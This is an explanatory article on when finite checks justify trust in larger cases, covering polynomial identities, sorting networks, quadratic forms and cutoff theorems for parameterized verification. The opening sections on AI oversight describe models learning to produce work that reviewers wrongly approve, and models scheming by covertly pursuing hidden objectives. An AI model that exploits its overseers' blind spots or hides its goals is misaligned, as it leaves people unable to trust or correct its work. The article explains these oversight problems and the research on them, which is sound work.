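# When checks on small and easy cases justify trust in large and hard ones

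## What does it mean to check small cases and trust large ones?

Checking small cases and trusting large ones is a form of inductive reasoning. Someone confirms a claim in every case up to a certain size, or in as many of those cases as time allows, and then relies on it in larger cases that nobody has checked. Mathematicians reason this way when a computer has confirmed a pattern for the first billion whole numbers and they start to believe it holds for all whole numbers. Engineers do it when they test a design on four machines and then install it on four hundred. People who oversee artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on this reasoning because they can often verify an AI system's work only on short or easy tasks but want to use the system for long and hard ones.

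Suppose a language model (a program that produces text, including computer code) writes a ten-line function that sorts a list of names. A programmer can read the function, run it on a few hundred lists and check the results. Now suppose the same model writes all the code for a payroll system. Leike (2023), an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, used a model-written code base in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* as an example of work that people cannot reliably evaluate, because it may contain many subtle bugs and people are not very good at finding them. Much of the programmer's confidence in the payroll system then has to come from the model's record on tasks like the sorting function.

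Automatic tests help, but a payroll system can pass them and still be poor work. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that AI agents (models that carry out a task over many steps) perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it.

METR grades a task by how long it takes a person. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so testing more capable models required new, longer tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. The same round of testing included work with no automatic check. METR asked models to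 design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A research project that an AI system runs for several months is therefore probably outside the tested range, because it is likely to take longer than the test tasks and to depend more on judgement.

### The inference

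Let P(n) be a claim about cases of size n, for instance "this program correctly sorts every list of n items". The inference then runs from one statement to another:

- Checked: P(n) is true for every n from 1 up to some number N.
- Relied on: P(n) is true for the larger n that somebody cares about.

Correct results on every case up to size N do not logically guarantee correct results on larger cases, however large N is. For example, a programmer might reserve exactly 1,000 slots of memory for the list that a program sorts. The program then sorts every list of up to 1,000 items but fails on a list of 1,001, and a tester who tries every length from 1 to 1,000 will see no fault. Extending the conclusion to unchecked cases requires something more, such as knowledge of how the program handles memory.

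The exact wording of P(n) matters. A computer can try all 3,628,800 orders of ten different items. Twenty items have about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, which would take about 77 years to try at a billion orders a second. So a tester who says that the program "works for twenty items" has almost certainly tried only a sample, and has already generalized from some lists of length twenty to all of them before generalizing to longer lists.

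For machine-learning systems, P(n) is usually a claim about rates, such as "the model gets at least 99% of tasks of size n right", where the tasks come from a stated source. A random sample can support such a claim. If the true error rate were 1%, a run of 300 successes would occur only about 5% of the time, so a tester who sees one has decent evidence that the error rate is lower. That evidence applies only to tasks of size n from that source. Another thousand successes at size n would narrow the estimate there, but would not reduce the uncertainty about the error rate at size 2n unless something connects the two.

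Checking an answer is also different from checking whatever produced it. A person can check that one list is sorted by reading down it. Showing that a program sorts every list is a different task. In the online discussion of *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, one participant attributed the difficulty to the word "every", because the verdict has to hold for any input, including one an adversary picked to fool the verifier. P(n), as stated above, is a claim of this demanding kind.

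### Size, difficulty and the cost of verifying

"We tested it on the simple cases" can mean that the cases were small, that they were easy, or that the answers took little effort to verify. These are different properties, but people confuse them, probably because they often occur together.

An instance is one particular case of a task, such as sorting one given list. Its size is a measurable quantity, such as the number of digits, items, machines or steps. Its difficulty is how likely a given solver is to fail on it, so difficulty depends on the solver. Verification effort is the work it takes to find out whether a proposed answer is right.

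A problem's size does not determine its difficulty, even in ordinary arithmetic. Adding two 900-digit numbers is a large problem but trivial for a computer, while a person with a pencil would probably make a mistake. (Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives this as a case where checking takes about as much work as solving.) Conversely, a two-line question in a mathematics competition can defeat nearly everyone who reads it. The MATH collection of competition problems, widely used by AI researchers, therefore sorts its problems into five levels of difficulty rather than by length.

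An answer can be much easier to check than to find, and factoring is an especially clear example. RSA-896 is a 270-digit number from a series of public challenges to find the two primes that multiply to give a specified number. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, published its two prime factors, each 135 digits long, after finding them with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, the search took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or as much computing as one graphics processor does in 30 years. Checking the result takes one multiplication, which by the method taught in school needs only 135 × 135 = 18,225 products of single digits. A reader can check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, so the full product must end in 391, as RSA-896 does. Many wrong pairs would also pass this partial check,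 but the full multiplication would rule them out.

Checking a factorization stays fast as the numbers grow. According to Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, finding the factors is practically impossible when they are two primes of 1,000 digits each, but checking them takes a split second. Nobody has to trust a factoring program on large numbers because it did well on small ones, since anyone can check a large answer by multiplying the factors. The inference from small to large only matters for tasks where verification becomes impractical or impossible somewhere above N.

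Verifying something can also take far more work than producing it. Wei's examples include an essay that takes longer to fact-check than to write, and a novel diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli") that takes a moment to propose and years to test on a general population. The diet also shows that a claim only five words long can be hard to check, and the same is true of much research judgement. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, ask how relevant a particular experiment on one model is for deciding whether the next model is scheming, by which they mean covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The question fits on a line and the answer might be a single number, yet experts may disagree about it. No calculation would settle their disagreement, whereas multiplication would settle whether proposed factors of RSA-896 are correct, even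 though that number takes up five lines of print.

The diet and the research judgement are hard to check for different reasons, though. A long enough trial would show whether the diet works, but it would be expensive. For the research judgement, it is unclear what procedure would give the right answer even with unlimited money. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, call a task crisp if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the answer, and fuzzy if it lacks such clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks can still be supervised. For example, almost everyone can recognise a picture of a bus, even though hardly anyone can say exactly what makes it one. The troublesome tasks are the fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

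Even that probably lumps too much together. The LessWrong post *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify with dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. One commenter on the post expects AI to take over some hard-to-verify tasks much sooner than others, namely those that are hard only because checking them takes a lot of resources. The effort needed to check a task can also fall. Wei points out that a competition problem becomes trivial to mark once someone has written the answer key, and that good test cases save a reviewer much tedious reading of code.

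A check that justifies trust in larger cases may not justify trust in harder ones, and the reverse is also true. A proof that a program sorts lists of every length shows that it works on long inputs, but that kind of proof doesn't help with a model that fails on short but subtle questions. Evidence that a model can solve harder problems than it met in training doesn't show how it will do over a month of work if all the problems tested fit on half a page.

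### The oversight problem

Developers train current language models partly on human judgement. People compare or rate a model's answers, and training adjusts the model to give more answers like the ones they preferred. Since people cannot rate millions of answers, developers usually also train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these judgements and score answers in people's place.

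The method's weakness is that it rewards approval, which matches correctness only as far as the judges can tell good work from bad. If the judges make systematic errors, the model learns to produce what they wrongly approve of. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the remaining mistakes will mostly be ones that reviewers are least likely to catch.

In a 2023 talk, Leike used a graph to describe the long-run problem. As AI progresses, it can do harder tasks, but the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate does not rise with it. Leike expected training from human judgement to begin failing around the point where AI can do harder tasks than people can reliably evaluate. In *Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 essay, Leike judged that people could still read and understand what models produced, and called the situation in which they no longer can an unsolved problem. The essay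 also reports that a research team at Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress.

Researchers use three terms for ways of dealing with this, and the terms are easy to confuse.

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people judge AI work they could not judge unaided, usually with help from other AI systems. In the code-base example, a second model points to a suspected bug, and the programmer only has to confirm that the bug is real, which is much easier than finding it.

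Easy-to-hard generalisation is how well a model does on hard problems after learning only from easy ones. For example, in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on problems from levels 1 to 3 of the MATH collection, then used them to score solutions to problems from levels 4 and 5.

Weak-to-strong generalisation is how well a strong model does when it learns from a weaker supervisor's flawed labels. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) describes experiments at OpenAI in which a small model labelled the training data for a larger one. The researchers compared the larger model with the small model and with a large model trained on the true answers.

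These approaches differ in what humans contribute on the hard task itself. In scalable oversight, people judge the hard task with help. In easy-to-hard generalisation, they supply no training labels for it. In weak-to-strong generalisation, people, or a small model standing in for them, supply labels that are often wrong.

Such methods are hard to test because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, one cannot measure whether good performance has carried over to a task without a way to evaluate performance on that task. Experimenters therefore use tasks whose answers they know and withhold those answers from the training. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, compare this practice to testing aircraft parts in wind tunnels. They argue that if a reward model that learned from simple mathematics questions can also grade university-level ones, it is more likely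 to cope with instructions that are harder still. That may well be right, but it is another inference from small cases to large ones, with "this training method works at difficulty n" in place of P(n). Developers want to use the method at difficulties where nobody knows the answers, which the experiments do not cover.

Checking some cases can justify trust in unchecked ones in three ways. A theorem may guarantee that if a claim holds up to some definite size, it holds at every size. A procedure may break the check of one large case into many small checks, each of which a person can do. Or there may be evidence that performance carries over, because results on small or easy cases have predicted results on larger or harder ones in the past.

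## When does checking small or easy cases prove every case?

A finite check proves a claim about infinitely many cases when a theorem shows that if the claim holds for the checked cases, it holds for all the others. Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved many such theorems, and each depends on a particular fact about the structure of the problem.

### Polynomials, sorting networks and quadratic forms

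The sum of the first n cubes, 1³ + 2³ + … + n³, equals n²(n + 1)²/4. Checking n = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 is enough to prove this for every whole number n. For these five cases, the sum and the formula both give 0, 1, 9, 36 and 100.

Five checks suffice because both sides are polynomials in n of degree at most 4, and two polynomials of degree at most d that agree at d + 1 points are equal everywhere. Otherwise their difference would be a non-zero polynomial of degree at most d with d + 1 roots, which is impossible because each root a contributes a factor (n − a). The formula has degree 4, and the sum is also a polynomial of degree 4 because 4k³ = k⁴ − (k − 1)⁴ + 6k² − 4k + 1. When this is added up from k = 1 to n, the fourth powers cancel except for n⁴, and the remaining terms are sums of lower powers, which are polynomials of degree at most 3 by the same argument.

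The step that bounds the degree is easy to overlook, but without it the five checks don't prove the formula. The formula n²(n + 1)²/4 + n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) also passes all five, because the extra term is zero at each of those points. At n = 5 it gives 345, while the true sum is 225. Its degree is 5, and five points aren't enough to determine a polynomial of that degree.

The same fact can prove every case in a continuous range. *Cutoff Theorems for the Equivalence of Parameterized Quantum Circuits (Extended)* (Ross and Wesley, 2025) applies it to quantum circuits, which are sequences of operations on quantum bits. Some operations are rotations by an angle θ that the user chooses later. Software rewrites such circuits to make them faster, and the new circuit should match the old one at every angle. After a change of variable, the entries of the matrices that describe the circuits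 become polynomials, apart from a factor that doesn't affect the comparison. In the paper's worked example, the polynomials have degree at most 4, so agreement at the five angles 0, π/2, π, 3π/2 and 2π proves agreement at all angles.

Ross and Wesley bound the degree by looking at how the angles appear in the circuit, without working out the polynomials. This bound can be far too high. In one of their examples, the circuit's output does not depend on the angle, yet the bound can be made as large as one likes. An overestimate means more tests, but the proof is still valid. The number of tests also grows quickly with the number of angles. If each angle needs five values, ten independent angles need 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. For such cases, Ross and Wesley offer a random test. If a tester picks each angle at random from a set of s values, two unequal circuits agree with probability at most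 d/s, where d is a bound on the total degree. With d = 40 and s = 4,000, that probability is at most 1%.

Sorting networks can be checked on inputs that are easy rather than small. A sorting network is a list of instructions, the same for all data, of the form "compare the items in positions i and j, and put the smaller one first". According to the 0-1 principle, a network that sorts every list of zeros and ones of a given length sorts every list of that length. Checking a network for 16 items therefore takes 2¹⁶ = 65,536 tests instead of one for each of the 16! (about 21 trillion) orderings.

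A faulty network shows why the principle holds. Suppose a network for three items compares positions 1 and 2, then positions 2 and 3, and stops. It turns the list 3, 2, 1 into 2, 3, 1 and then into 2, 1, 3, which leaves the 2 ahead of the 1. Now replace every number greater than 1 with 1 and the remaining number with 0. The input becomes 1, 1, 0, and the network turns it into 1, 0, 1, which leaves a 1 ahead of a 0. The same method works whenever any network leaves an item ahead of a smaller item y. Replace everything greater than y with 1 and everything else with 0. The replacement never reverses the order of two items, so making it before or after an instruction gives the same result. The failure on the original list therefore also occurs on a list of 0s and 1s.

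Testing only lists of 0s and 1s is enough for a network because it does nothing with its items except compare them, at positions fixed in advance. An ordinary program can do more. For example, it could sort lists of 0s and 1s correctly but return any other list unchanged. It would then pass all 65,536 tests and fail on almost everything else. For a network of 20 items, testing every ordering would take 77 years, while testing the 1,048,576 lists of 0s and 1s would take about a thousandth of a second at the same speed.

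The 15 theorem is more surprising, because checking the same nine numbers is enough for every member of a large family. It concerns quadratic forms, which are expressions such as x² + y² + z² + w² or x² + 2y² + 5z² + 5w². A form represents a number if it equals that number for some integer values of its variables. The theorem applies to forms that are positive unless all their variables are zero and that have integer coefficients, with even coefficients on any cross terms such as xy. If such a form represents 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 10, 14 and 15, it represents every positive integer. John Conway and William Schneeberger proved this in 1993, and Manjul Bhargava later found a much shorter proof.

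Bhargava's proof builds up forms one variable at a time, adding each variable so that the form represents the smallest number it previously missed. A form that represents 1 must contain x², after a suitable change of variables. Since x² misses 2, it must be enlarged, and there are essentially only two ways to do so: x² + y², which misses 3, and x² + 2y², which misses 5. Each of these can in turn be enlarged in finitely many ways to represent the number it misses. The branching stops by the time the forms have five variables, and the nine numbers in the theorem are exactly the missed numbers found in this process. A form that represents all nine must therefore contain one of the forms at which the branching stops, and those represent every positive integer.

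All nine numbers are necessary. For example, the form x² + 2y² + 5z² + 5w² represents every positive integer except 15, so a test that stopped at 14 would miss the failure. The matrix condition excludes forms with odd cross terms. If these are allowed, a similar theorem by Bhargava and Jonathan Hanke applies, but it requires checking 29 numbers, the largest of which is 290.

### Systems made of copies

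Computer scientists have looked for finite checks of this kind mainly to verify parameterized systems, which are families of systems built from the same parts, with one system for each number n of parts. For example, a protocol that lets machines on a network take turns should work for any number of machines. A model checker (a program that explores every state a finite system can reach) can determine whether the protocol works for four or five machines, but it cannot check every n.

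Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues, in *Decidability in Parameterized Verification*, survey this field and give a general way of describing such a family. It has the following ingredients:

- A process template is a machine with a fixed, finite set of states and moves. Every part of the system, called a process, is a copy of it. (Some systems use two or more templates, for instance one for a server and one for its clients.)
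- A communication graph for each n determines which copies can interact. The copies may form a ring, for example, or a network in which everyone can reach everyone.
- A specification states what the system should do over time. It is a formula of temporal logic, a language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", and it ranges over the processes: "for every two different processes i and j, it is always true that i and j are not both writing".

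The parameterized model checking problem is to decide whether M(n), the system with n copies, satisfies the specification for every n. The natural approach is to check a few small values of n and assume that any fault in a large system would also appear in a small one. A cutoff theorem proves that assumption.

The formal definition, which Jacobs and Sakr (2017), in *Analyzing Guarded Protocols*, give for one type of system, concerns a class of templates and a class of specifications. A number c is a cutoff for these classes if, for every template and every specification φ in them and every n ≥ c,

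M(n) satisfies φ if and only if M(c) satisfies φ.

One run of the model checker on M(c) then shows whether the specification holds for every larger system, and separate runs check the finitely many smaller ones. Because the definition uses "if and only if", a specification that fails at size c also fails at every larger size, which rules out false alarms. The definition covers whole classes, so a single c must work for every template in the class, including ones that nobody has designed yet.

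### Token rings

Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi proved the best-known cutoffs in 1995. They apply to rings of identical processes that pass a single token around in one direction. The token might give its holder the right to use a shared printer. *Ameliorating the State Explosion Problem* (Namjoshi 1998) gives the full model and proof. An arbitrary process starts with the token. The token carries no data, so only its location matters. Only some moves require the token. Processes move one at a time, except when one hands the token to the next. A process that has the token must eventually pass it on.

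The cutoff depends on how many processes the specification mentions at once, and on whether some of them must be neighbours.

| Processes that the claim mentions | Example | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Any one process i | If i is trying to use the printer, it eventually does | 2 |
| Any process i and its neighbour i + 1 | i and i + 1 never use the printer at the same time | 3 |
| Any two different processes i and j | i and j never use the printer at the same time | 4 |
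| Any neighbours i and i + 1, and any j other than i | After i starts its task, neither i nor j starts one until i + 1 has done so | 5 |

These numbers do not depend on the template, which may have five states or five million. If the template has ten states, a ring of four has at most 10,000 combinations of states, which a model checker can search almost instantly. A ring of 100 has up to 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, but the theorem makes searching them unnecessary.

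The proof shows that the processes in the specification behave the same way in a large ring as in a small one. Take mutual exclusion, the claim in the third row, and a ring of 100 processes numbered from 0 to 99. All the processes are copies of one template and the ring looks the same from every position, so it is enough to consider pairs that include process 0. Processes 0 and 37, for example, have 36 processes between them on one side and 62 on the other.

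We can compare this with processes 0 and 2 in a ring of four, which have one process in each gap. A state of the large ring matches a state of the small ring if each of the two processes of interest is in the same local state in both rings and the token is in the corresponding place: with the first process, with the second, or in the corresponding gap. The token's exact position within a gap does not matter, and neither do the local states of the processes there.

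Namjoshi then has to show that matching states stay matched as the rings run:

- If process 37 makes a move of its own in the large ring, process 2 is in the same local state and can make the same move in the small one.
- If the token moves from process 12 to process 13, nothing has changed for the pair, and the small ring can stay as it is.
- If process 36 hands the token to process 37, the single process in the small ring's gap must hand it to process 2. That process may not be ready to do so, but it has to pass the token on eventually, so it can move until it is ready. None of those moves affects the pair.

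Together, the 36 processes in a gap act like one process, keeping the token for a while and then passing it on. The same reasoning works from the small ring to the large one, so every run of either ring has a counterpart in the other, in which the two processes of interest go through the same changes in the same order.

A pair of neighbours must be matched with a pair that also has one empty gap, either processes 0 and 1 or processes 0 and 3 in the ring of four. By Namjoshi's Reduction Theorem, two selections of processes from rings of different sizes behave equivalently if they can be paired so that a gap is empty in one ring exactly when the corresponding gap is empty in the other. Each cutoff in the table is the number of selected processes plus one process to fill each nonempty gap. A single process leaves one such gap, so its cutoff is 2. Two neighbours also leave one, so theirs is 3.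 Two processes that are not neighbours leave two, which gives 4, and a neighbouring pair with a separate third process also leaves two, which gives 5.

The two runs match in the order of their changes but not in the number of steps. The large ring needs at least 37 steps to carry the token from process 0 to process 37, and the small ring needs only two to carry it from process 0 to process 2. Emerson and Namjoshi therefore exclude the operator "next", which refers to the state exactly one step later and so allows a specification to count steps. For instance, a specification with "next" could require that process 0 can have the token back exactly three steps after sending it. This is possible in a ring of four if the other processes can pass the token on at once, from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 0. In a ring of five the token takes at least four steps to return, so the requirement fails.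 Repeating a state any number of times doesn't affect "always", "eventually" and "until", so a specification that uses only these operators holds in both rings or in neither.

Engineers can also use the theorem to design a system. Jacobs and Bloem (2014), in *Parameterized Synthesis*, consider an arbiter, a device that grants requests from any number of clients. Each request must eventually receive a grant, and no two clients may have a grant at once. Their method searches for a template that meets the specification in a small ring, and the cutoff theorem then guarantees that copies of that template work in a ring of any size. Khalimov (2018), in *Reactive Synthesis*, extends this approach to the arbiter of AMBA, an industrial standard for connecting the parts of a chip. This required extending the cutoff and finding a way to split up the specification.

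But the conditions on the model are strict. Namjoshi also shows that if the token carries even one bit of data, no algorithm can decide the question for every template. In *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems*, Aminof, Jacobs and colleagues (2013) find small cutoffs for some other arrangements, such as stars, but none if processes may choose which direction to send the token.

### Guarded protocols

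In a guarded protocol, a process can run a test, called a guard, on the states of the other processes before it moves, but it cannot tell which process is in which state. A disjunctive guard requires at least one other process to be in one of a given set of states. For example, a worker may start only once some other process has reached the state "ready". A conjunctive guard requires all other processes to be in one of a given set of states. For example, a process may start writing to a file only if no other process is reading or writing it. Such protocols can describe how the processors in a computer keep their copies of shared data consistent.

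Emerson and Vineet Kahlon proved cutoffs for both kinds in 2000. Unlike the token-ring cutoffs, these grow with |Q|, the number of states in the template.

- With disjunctive guards only, |Q| + 2 is a cutoff. For a five-state process this is 7, and seven such processes have at most 5⁷ = 78,125 combinations of states.
- With conjunctive guards only, 2|Q| + 1 is a cutoff under two restrictions: a process can stay in its initial state for as long as it likes, and a process in its initial state never makes anyone else's guard false. For a five-state process the cutoff is 11, with at most 5¹¹ = 48,828,125 combinations.

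With disjunctive guards, one process in the state "ready" satisfies the guard as well as a thousand would. If something goes wrong for one process in a system of a thousand, the small system can therefore reproduce it. One process enters each of the five states, in the order in which those states first became occupied in the large run, and stays there. From then on, every guard that was true in the large run is also true in the small one, so the process of interest can repeat exactly what it did before. Together with the process of interest, these make |Q| + 1 processes. The last one keeps the run going if the process of interest stops moving for good. Conversely, adding a process to a small system can never make a disjunctive guard false, so anything that happens in the small system can also happen in a larger one.

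Removing processes, by contrast, can never make a conjunctive guard false. A small system can reproduce the behaviour of one or two processes from a large run by having them repeat their moves while every other process stays in its initial state. The restrictions keep these idle processes from interfering, as they would if a process in its initial state could block others or could not stay there.

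Deadlocks, in which no process can move, need more processes, because some processes must block the others. Two per state are enough. A guard ignores the process that is testing it, so adding a second process in the state "writing" can change a guard's value for the first writer, but adding a third changes no guard's value for any process. If a large system is deadlocked, a smaller one that keeps one process in each state that had one, and two in each state that had two or more, leaves every guard with the same value and is therefore deadlocked too.

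Jacobs and Sakr point out that this makes the cutoff of 2|Q| + 1 unnecessarily large for many purposes. Their example is a protocol for readers and writers with five states: idle, trying to read, reading, trying to write and writing. A model checker needs the larger bound to rule out deadlock. Once it has done so, k + 1 processes suffice for a claim about k of them. The claim that no process reads or writes while another is writing is about two processes, so checking three proves it for any number of readers and writers.

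Jacobs and Sakr also reduce the cutoff for disjunctive guards to |G| + k + 1, where |G| is the number of different guards in the system. A template may have many states that no other process ever tests, and these no longer increase the cutoff. For a claim about one process, a five-state template with two guards now needs four copies instead of seven. Earlier work had proved that the old cutoff was the smallest that holds for all templates of a given size, so Jacobs and Sakr could improve on it only by using more information about the template than its number of states.

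The original bounds are not suitable for every claim, because Emerson and Kahlon did not require the scheduler, which decides which process moves next, to be fair. If the scheduler never lets a certain process move, any claim that the process eventually gets its turn is false, whatever the size of the system. Khalimov therefore describes the older results as of limited use for such claims. With a scheduler that lets every process move again and again, Jacobs and Sakr's cutoff for disjunctive guards rises to |Q| + |G| + k, or eight copies in the same example.

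### A cutoff for software that translates models

A theorem in *Tractable Verification of Model Transformations* (Lúcio, 2026) applies the idea to the size of a program's input instead of the number of processes. It covers programs that translate one kind of design document into another, such as a diagram of classes into the outline of a Java program. A typical claim about such a program is that whenever a class in the diagram has an attribute, the corresponding Java class has a matching field.

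The theorem gives a size K such that if the claim fails on any diagram, it fails on one with at most K elements. Lúcio derives three formulas for K and takes the smallest result. One of them is

K = p × (1 + (m − 1) × r × d) × (a + 1).

Here p is the size of the largest pattern in the claim, r is the number of translation rules that bear on it, and m is the largest number of elements any of these rules has to match. The depth d measures how far rules build on the results of earlier rules, and a is the largest number of extra elements that one element requires for the diagram to be valid. The claim about attributes has p = 2 because each side has two elements, a class and an attribute on one and a Java class and a field on the other. With r = 3, m = 2, d = 1 and a = 1, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 1 × 3 × 1) × 2 = 16.

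The theorem has conditions on both the program and the claim. Each rule may match only a fixed number of directly connected elements, so it cannot follow chains of unlimited length. Rules run in ordered layers and can refer back only to the results of earlier layers. They may add to the output but never delete or change anything. Attributes such as names and numbers must have finitely many possible values. Lúcio's tool replaces unlimited values with a finite set, so a proof carries over only if the claim does not depend on the distinctions lost. The claim must have the form "for every occurrence of one small pattern in the input, a certain small pattern occurs in the output."

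Suppose the claim fails on a huge diagram because some attribute has no field. We can delete everything except that attribute, its class, and the few elements that the rules and the validity of the diagram require. The rules only add to the output, so the larger diagram's output contains everything the program builds from the smaller one. Since the field is missing from the larger output, it is also missing from the smaller one.

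This argument fails for claims that something does not exist. For example, if a program writes one file per class, the claim that its output contains at most 1,000 files fails on a diagram with 1,001 classes. Deleting any class makes the failure disappear, so no smaller diagram reveals it. Lúcio excludes such claims, claims that require an element to be unique, and rules that fire only when something is absent.

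The published proof sketch seems to have a gap here. By the paper's definition, a rule that refers back to an earlier result fires only if exactly one result matches. A large diagram might contain a second match, which would stop the rule. If the smaller diagram contains only one, the rule fires there and builds something that the larger output lacks. The sketch checks that the earlier result still exists in the larger output, but not that it is still unique. The argument would work if duplicates could not arise, or if the rule fired once for every match.

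Lúcio tested the method on 29 translation programs and 899 claims. It proved 552 of the claims, found counterexamples to 345, some of which were deliberate tests, and ran out of time on the other two. The theorem's bound was often too large to use directly, so the tool also calculates a separate limit for each type of element. In one case this reduced a bound of 735 to 6.

### Why these proofs work

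In all of these systems, the large cases are built in the same way as the small ones. Every process in a token ring runs the same template, which does not refer to the number of processes. If a programmer added a rule that let process 500 print without the token, a ring of four would still pass the test for mutual exclusion, but the theorem would no longer apply because process 500 would not be a copy of the template. Much ordinary software is more like this altered ring. A payroll system might contain hundreds of different tax rules, and proving four of them correct would not show that a fifth is correct.

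The systems and the claims also distinguish between numbers only up to a limit. A disjunctive guard depends only on whether at least one process satisfies it, so one process has the same effect as a thousand. If a designer allowed guards such as "at least 1,000 other processes are ready", that guard would never be true in a check of seven processes. A cutoff might still exist, but it would have to be above 1,000. The program in the previous section that reserved exactly 1,000 slots of memory has a similar threshold. For polynomials, the limit is the degree. A polynomial of degree 4 can be zero at any four chosen points, but nowhere else. The 15 theorem fits this description less well, since its proof depends on there being finitely many ways to enlarge a form.

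The bound also has to come from a proof that does not depend on the results of the check. For any single system and claim, there is always some size c such that if the claim holds up to c, it holds everywhere. If the claim is true for every n, c = 1 works, and if it first fails at size m, c = m works. But a tester who does not know whether the claim ever fails cannot tell which case applies, even after a long run of successes. Emerson and Namjoshi's theorem is useful because it shows, before anyone looks at the template, that four processes are enough to check mutual exclusion in a token ring.

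## Can the size at which checking may stop always be calculated?

No program can calculate the cutoff for every system, even if each system consists of identical and very simple processes. A program can calculate it for some narrower classes of system, but the cutoff may be too large to be useful.

As the previous section explained, a cutoff always exists for a single system and a single claim. It is 1 if the claim never fails, and otherwise the size at which the claim first fails. Some program prints the right number, but that doesn't help unless we know which program it is. A useful method would have to take the description of any system in some class and return a cutoff for it.

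A method for calculating a cutoff c would also settle whether the claim holds at every size, because a tester could calculate c and then run a model checker on sizes 1 to c. The method need not find the smallest cutoff, since checking extra sizes does no harm. So if no program can decide whether the claim holds at every size, no program can calculate a cutoff either.

In *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems*, Apt and Kozen (1986) proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether a claim holds at every size. They considered families of finite systems in which a program generates the nth system from n. For example, the nth system could run some fixed program for n steps and raise an alarm if that program has stopped by then. The claim "the alarm never sounds" then holds at every size exactly if the fixed program runs forever.

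The halting problem is to decide whether a given program runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program solves it for all programs. Suppose a program H did. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own text, loops forever if H predicts that D stops, and stops if H predicts that D loops. H would be wrong about D in either case, so H cannot exist.

In 1988 Ichiro Suzuki proved the same result for identical processes in a one-way ring with a single token that carries a value. This answers the objection that the earlier families are artificial because the nth system need not consist of n copies of anything. It is also why the small cutoffs for rings require a blank token.

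### Simulating a two-counter machine

The standard proof, which Bloem and colleagues outline, uses a two-counter machine. This is a program with two counters, A and B, which hold whole numbers and start at 0. It has three kinds of instruction:

- Add 1 to a counter and go to a stated instruction.
- If a counter is 0, go to one stated instruction. Otherwise, subtract 1 from it and go to another.
- Stop.

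Two-counter machines are slow, but Marvin Minsky showed that they can simulate any other program. Therefore, no program can decide, for every two-counter machine, whether it ever stops.

A system of n + 1 processes can simulate the first n steps of such a machine. One process, the controller, keeps track of the current instruction. Each of the other n processes is empty, marked A or marked B. The value of counter A is the number of processes marked A, so the system can store numbers that no single process could.

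In a ring, the controller can use the token to change and test the counters. To add 1 to A, it sends the token round with the message "add to A". The first empty process marks itself A and changes the message to "done", and the remaining processes pass the token on. To subtract 1 from A, the controller sends the message "remove an A". The first process marked A becomes empty and changes the message to "done". If the message comes back unchanged, no process is marked A, so the counter is 0. All the processes can be copies of one template, and the one that starts with the token acts as the controller.

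This method doesn't work with a blank token, because the token's arrival gives a process no information about whether the others are storing 3 or 3,000.

Each step adds at most 1 to the counters, so n storage processes have enough room for n steps. If the room runs out, the simulation goes no further. The claim "the controller never reaches the instruction to stop" is true at every size if the two-counter machine runs forever. If the machine stops after t steps, the claim is false for every system with at least t storage processes, and perhaps for some smaller ones.

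Suppose a machine stops after 40,000 steps, and the sum of its counters peaks at 5,000. Every system with fewer than 5,000 storage processes runs out of room and passes the check, but the system with 5,000 fails. A method that always found the cutoff would have to return at least 5,000 for this machine, and a large enough number for every other two-counter machine. Anyone could then learn whether a given machine stops by checking the systems up to that size, but no method can determine this for every two-counter machine.

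The same argument covers other arrangements, such as protocols that mix disjunctive and conjunctive guards. The previous section gave cutoffs for protocols with only one of these kinds, but Bloem and colleagues report that no program can decide the question for protocols with both. A conjunctive guard makes it easy to test a counter for zero, since it can require that no other process is marked A.

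### Cutoffs that are computable but very large

In a broadcast protocol, one process sends a message and all the others react to it at once. For these protocols, no program can decide every claim that something eventually happens, or happens again and again. But a program can decide whether some process ever reaches an error state, and can calculate the cutoff for that question.

The program describes each situation by a list of the number of processes in each state. It starts from the smallest situation that contains the error, one process in the error state, and works backwards to find the smallest situations from which the error is one step away, then two steps away, and so on. The smallest situations are enough because a larger group of processes in the same states can do whatever the smaller one could. The search must end because in any infinite sequence of such lists, some later list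 is at least as large in every entry as an earlier one. If the search reaches a situation in which all processes are in the initial state, the number of processes there is the size at which the error first appears.

*Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* (Jaber, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with 11 states in which this number is 16. An opening broadcast sends one process into an inner cycle of three states and all the others into an outer cycle of five. Each time an outer process then broadcasts the message "a", it drops out for good, and the inner process and the remaining outer processes move one state forward. When the inner process and the outer group are both in the last state of their cycles, a final message, "b", can take a process into the error state.

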